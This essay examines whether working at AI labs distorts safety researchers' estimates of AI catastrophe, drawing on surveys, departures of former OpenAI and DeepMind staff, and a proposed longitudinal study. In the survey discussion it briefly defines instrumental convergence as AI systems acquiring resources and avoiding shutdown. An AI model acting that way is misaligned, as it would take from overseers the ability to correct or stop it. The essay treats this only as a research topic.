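In most offices, colleagues' opinions are only partly independent. Lab colleagues test the same models with the same tools and read the same internal reports. They also all chose to work there, so if thirty of them are optimistic, that may mostly reflect who took the job. A researcher deciding how much weight to give their optimism could ask each of them what they have seen that she hasn't, and count each distinct answer once.

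Separating her own reading of the arguments from her deference to other people would also help. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy does this in *lukeprog's quick takes*. His "inside view" since 2010 has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose all power. His "all-things-considered view", in which he also weighs comparable cases and the beliefs of others who study the subject, is more agnostic.

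If a lab researcher's inside view stays at 40 percent while her all-things-considered view falls to 20 percent, she is deferring to her colleagues. That may be a mistake, but she knows she is doing it and can tell a regulator both numbers. If her inside view also falls without new evidence or arguments, distortion becomes a more likely explanation.

### Surveys that recorded employers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people, about 38 percent, replied. The median answer was 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the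 second, and the averages were about 30 and 40 percent.

On the second question, OpenAI's respondents gave a median of 26 percent and an average of 21, while MIRI's gave a median of 70 and an average of 80. Most of the other respondents from outside the labs gave answers closer to OpenAI's than to MIRI's. Bensinger also calculated figures for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, a group that included people at OpenAI, research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy. Their median was also 26 percent, and their average was 28.

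The sample is too small to support a much stronger conclusion. Only 27 people named an employer, five of them at MIRI and none at DeepMind. The 17 who named none were more worried than OpenAI's staff, with a median of 35 percent, and some of them may have worked at labs. Respondents also knew that the person surveying them was from MIRI and put a high probability on disaster, which may have influenced their answers.

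Bensinger ran the survey about five months after Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, so some of the company's most worried staff had probably just gone. He also sent the questions to people who had recently left OpenAI. Comparing their answers with those of the people who stayed would have been useful, but the published results don't identify the former staff as a group.

The previous August, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) had sent 135 researchers the survey reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, and 75 (56 percent) replied. The twelve organisations they list as contacted don't include OpenAI or DeepMind, so few if any respondents seem to have been lab staff. Respondents gave a median of 10 percent and an average of 23 percent for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.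 OpenAI's respondents in Bensinger's survey gave a much higher median, 26 percent, but a slightly lower average, 21 percent.

The lower median is weak evidence that working at OpenAI makes people worry more. The two surveys worded their questions differently. Clarke and colleagues gave respondents a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. In their survey, one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. If such differences in method can move the median from 30 percent to 10 among broadly similar people, a gap of five or ten points between employers could easily be an accident.

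Later surveys are much larger but mostly reach other people. AI Impacts, a research group, polls researchers who have published at the main AI conferences. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, it invited about 20,000 researchers to its third poll, and half of those who answered gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. About 2,800 took part, roughly one in seven.

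AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people who quit partway can't have distorted this result much. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the last page, and the median would still be 5 percent if everyone who dropped out had been among the least worried. But this calculation leaves out people who never started the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions, thought many assumed a doomer's perspective, and declined to take part.

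Dividing such a sample into industry and academic authors wouldn't help much either, because industry includes engineers who work on speech recognition or advertising. Including them would hide any effect of working on safety at a leading lab.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their opinions and their familiarity with ideas from safety research. Only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might read more about them. Either way, ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for optimism among safety researchers at labs, who know them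 well.

None of these surveys can separate selection, learning and distortion, because each collected answers from people only once. If OpenAI's respondents had been half as worried as everyone else, all three would have explained the difference equally well.

### What people said after they left

Former staff's public statements allow a rough comparison over time. Jan Leike wrote in December 2022, while leading alignment work at OpenAI, that he was optimistic about its approach. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time". His team had been short of computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 percent of the company's supply.

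Leike says he came to think worse of the company while he worked there, and most outsiders found out only when he left. This fits self-censorship, or ordinary discretion, much better than belief distortion. He doesn't seem to have lost faith in his kind of research, since he was doing similar work at Anthropic before the end of the month. But people who leave after a quarrel may remember their doubts as older or stronger than they were, and Leike didn't publish a record of his doubts as they developed that could be used to check his account.

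Daniel Kokotajlo gave estimates of AI risk both before and after working at OpenAI. Before joining in 2022, he reviewed a report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy and put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 65 percent. After leaving in 2024, he told The New York Times that there was a 70 percent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The two questions differ somewhat, but two years at OpenAI clearly hadn't reassured him. He said he had lost trust in its leaders.

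Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years and left in late 2024. Nolan reports that he then called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble", said no lab had a solution to alignment, and described himself as "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He also said he would miss many parts of the job. Without an estimate of the risk from when he joined, outsiders can't tell whether he was already terrified then or became so at OpenAI.

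Irving left Google DeepMind to work for the British government's AI safety institute. In the explanation Ngo quotes, Irving says that safety work at labs also speeds up AI, and that he had hoped the benefits would outweigh this. He still thought the arguments for such work were right in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Leaving doesn't appear to have changed his mind about the arguments, but it meant he no longer had to rely on them.

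Ngo's reluctance to doubt Sam Altman looks more like distortion. Even so, he probably stopped trusting Altman before leaving OpenAI, since the chip-factory plans that changed his mind were in the news in February 2024 and he left that November. He also thinks he could hardly have reached his present views without seeing prestigious institutions fail up close, and without the money he earned there. If so, what he learned on the job made him more critical of the labs. He adds that most alignment researchers at OpenAI seemed to get worse at dealing with dishonest or power-seeking people, though this is only his impression.

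In the week after Leike's resignation, Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the departures were themselves cause for alarm. He reasoned that OpenAI had the best models and a great deal of money, so a safety researcher who left was giving up perhaps the best chance to work on the problem he considered most important. Salib concluded that people like Leike would leave only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this explanation because both leaders could have moved to equally well-paid work on capabilities.

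Salib's argument is good evidence that the people who left were sincere, but weaker evidence about OpenAI. Leike had another lab to go to, so he gave up less than Salib supposed. A researcher can also leave because of a bad relationship with a manager. The argument also leaves out the people who stayed, who had seen much of the same evidence and either read it differently or thought they could do more good inside.

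Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on long-term risk had left. Departures on that scale could change a company's average opinion a lot, even if nobody changed their mind. For example, if 30 such people had an average risk estimate of 20 percent, and the 14 who left averaged 30 percent, the 16 who stayed would average about 11 percent.

Former employees who speak in public aren't a fair sample of those who leave. Someone who left reassured has little reason to announce it, and reporters have little reason to write about it. Others kept quiet because of OpenAI's exit agreements. People who refused to join are even less visible. Jan Kulveit made this point to Ngo, who had praised Kokotajlo's integrity. Kulveit argued that if Kokotajlo had seen the problem earlier and never joined OpenAI, he would have struggled to get noticed.

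The absence of public resignations is also hard to interpret. Ngo pointed out that nobody had publicly resigned from Anthropic over its move to building the most capable models, which he considered a dramatic change of strategy. He suspected that employees had got used to it one small step at a time. But people who would have objected may never have joined, or may have left quietly. Others may have seen good reasons for the change. Coxon's public resignation in September 2026 shows that an Anthropic researcher could leave in protest, but one resignation from a company of thousands is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

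### Staff who speak up while employed

Some lab employees have said alarming things without resigning first. In his 2022 defence of OpenAI, Jacob Hilton wrote that he would probably prefer the company to slow down. OpenAI's leaders had reviewed the draft, so they let him disagree with them publicly about something important. After leaving, Hilton helped write the 2024 open letter on the right to warn. His concerns seem to have been similar before and after he left, though he stated them more forcefully afterward.

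In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Some people working at AI labs signed it, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, which was openly trying to build superintelligence.

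Unpopular opinions can survive inside a lab too. Ngo recalls Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that human-level AI might be about six years away, when almost nobody there except Shane Legg was sympathetic to the idea. Leike's date was somewhat too early, but he saw where the field was going before most of his colleagues did.

These cases refute the strongest versions of the worry, which are that a lab job makes every researcher lose their fears and that labs punish everyone who expresses them. If critics treat each quiet employee as proof of co-option and each outspoken one as an exception, no evidence could count against their theory.

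The same cases don't rule out weaker versions of the worry. If ten of a lab's hundred safety researchers speak freely and the other ninety have each softened their views a little, outsiders will hear only about the ten. Even employees who speak out may have softened their views somewhat. One who publicly gives a 15 percent chance of an AI catastrophe might have said 25 percent at a university, and outsiders could miss the difference because both numbers sound alarming.

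Outspoken staff mostly discuss the industry as a whole, or risks that are still some years away. A call to ban superintelligence does an employer little harm if nobody expects a ban soon. An employee who writes that last month's safety test of a particular model was worthless could delay a product, and examples of that are much harder to find. Confidentiality agreements would explain much of the difference.

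Carlsmith published his announcement, which is often used as a counterexample to the worry, after leaving Open Philanthropy and before starting at Anthropic. In it, he gave his double-digit estimate and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He didn't think any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself. The announcement shows that Anthropic will hire someone who says such things in public, but because it predates his job there, it can't show how several years at the company affect a person's beliefs or speech.

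He had also heard that Anthropic's staff were prone to groupthink and too confident that the company would put safety first. He found this hard to assess from outside and planned to judge it once he knew the culture. If he now decides that the criticism was unfair, even he might find it hard to tell whether he reached that view by watching his colleagues or absorbed it from them.

### Pressure on people outside the labs

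Outsiders' opinions are subject to similar pressures, so they aren't a useful comparison for those of lab staff. In a discussion of Bensinger's results, one person recalled two occasions of stating unusually low probabilities to people who might have found high ones off-putting. The person hadn't done this deliberately and noticed only afterward. The same person had felt uneasy about answering 65 percent in a survey where respected colleagues would probably say 10.

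Bensinger thought people often understated their estimates of the danger in public, because they could sound like sober scientists by calling it unlikely but worth worrying about, and would sound alarmist if they called it probable. Another participant objected that in that case anonymous surveys should have produced higher estimates, yet three earlier ones had produced lower estimates than Bensinger's survey. The objection is fair, but the surveys also differed in whom they asked and how.

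Researchers can also give low estimates because they want strong evidence before accepting a strange conclusion. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* discusses such differences in outlook and quotes a complaint about early Covid-19 coverage, when journalists told readers not to panic. The complaint was that if those journalists thought there was even a 10 percent chance of a devastating pandemic, that should have been the headline. Two researchers who both say 10 percent can sound completely different, so tone is a poor guide to what either believes.

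The best-documented dispute about social pressure outside the labs concerns Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, published a report estimating that transformative AI would most likely arrive around the middle of the century. The next year Carlsmith, then her colleague, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. Both later became more alarmed, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate was above 10 percent.

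In 2026 Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast and attributed much of the error to her estimate of how fast algorithms improve. A reader suggested instead that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had got that estimate right, the reader argued, she would have adjusted others until the answer sounded reasonable. The reader thought Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate might have the same cause, but didn't accuse either of them of deliberate deception.

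The reader's evidence was that both had changed their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them. Cotra had written that her revision came mostly from further thought and talking to people, and less from events. She had also made about five separate changes that shortened her forecast, so the original model had left plenty of room for adjustment.

Alexander replied that looking into the matter had made him believe the theory of social pressure less. He said Cotra had little choice of study, because only one on algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. She had rounded its figure down and said so, and rounding up would still have given a date far too late. The critic conceded that the theory was worryingly hard to disprove. Another reader said that guessing at forecasters' motives had repeatedly misled him, and that he did better by looking at their statements and track records.

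Neither side proved its case. Cotra's explanation of her revision is what someone would write after either honestly rethinking her views or absorbing her friends' opinions. If a lab researcher had given the same explanation for becoming less worried, many critics would have taken it as a sign of co-option. They should apply the same standard to people who become more worried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that many people soften their warnings for the sake of polite company. Muehlhauser denies that social pressure explains why his own statements differ from Yudkowsky's. He says the two of them mainly disagree about how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood technology. He also says openly that his all-things-considered view is milder than his inside view because he gives weight to other people's opinions. But if those people have softened what they say in public, he will take on some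 of their caution without feeling any pressure himself.

Safety researchers outside the labs also depend on funders. Most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A commenter told Muehlhauser that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether an applicant got a grant, while criticising Open Philanthropy mattered much less. Muehlhauser later posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising AI companies, though he had to correct the list because two of the critics worked for a publication it had never funded. The examples show that grantees can criticise the labs, but they don't address the commenter's concern about whether grantees can safely criticise their funders. Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic, so this money isn't entirely separate from the labs.

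A grant-funded researcher usually has less to lose than a lab employee with millions in equity. But she may have only one or two possible funders, while an employee who falls out with one lab can often go to another. Outsiders also face pressure toward both high and low estimates of risk. A MIRI employee would probably surprise colleagues by announcing a 5 percent chance of AI catastrophe, and people who hope to advise governments may prefer not to announce an 80 percent chance. Averaging outsiders' opinions won't necessarily cancel out these pressures, because the average depends on which outsiders a survey reaches.

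### A study that could decide the matter

To find out how working at a lab changes what people believe and say, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. They could start with everyone who applies for a safety job at several labs in a given year. Before learning whether they were hired, applicants would confidentially give an independent body two estimates of the risk from AI, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also takes other people's views into account, along with their main arguments. They would also record what they were willing to say in public. They would answer again every year, including after they left the lab.

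The study would compare people who took lab jobs with people the labs turned down and people who declined offers. Suppose all three groups start at an average of 30 percent, and three years later those who took jobs have fallen to 18 percent and the other two groups to 25 percent. Public news would then account for about 5 points of the fall, and something about the job would account for the other 7. If those who took jobs had instead started at 18 percent and stayed there, selection would explain their lower average.

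The two comparison groups have different possible biases. Rejected applicants may have been weaker researchers, and people who declined an offer may have been more worried or had better alternatives. Similar results from both groups would therefore be fairly convincing. The study would also have to keep following people who left, since average worry among current staff would fall whenever the most worried employees resigned.

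The study would still need to separate learning from distortion. Outside evaluators who see the same internal results could help. If their estimates also fell to 18 percent, the evidence was probably reassuring. If their estimates stayed at 25 percent, distortion would be more likely, and more likely still if researchers who left the lab raised their estimates again without learning anything new. The gap between researchers' confidential and public estimates would measure self-censorship.

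The study would have to be large, because people's estimates change a lot even when they stay in the same job. Carlsmith's doubled in about a year while he was at Open Philanthropy. If individual changes typically vary by 15 points, reliably detecting a 5-point effect would take about 140 people in each group. OpenAI had only about 30 alignment researchers in 2022. Several labs together could probably supply enough now, though recruiting 140 people who had declined an offer would be harder.

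Training programmes could collect sealed estimates without the labs' help. MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety and sends graduates to both labs and nonprofits, could ask each class for estimates before anyone accepts a job. This would not allow a comparison with rejected applicants, but it would give later researchers a baseline.

People who know that a study is checking them for drift may take more care to avoid it. That would be good for them, but it would make the study underestimate how much everyone else drifts.
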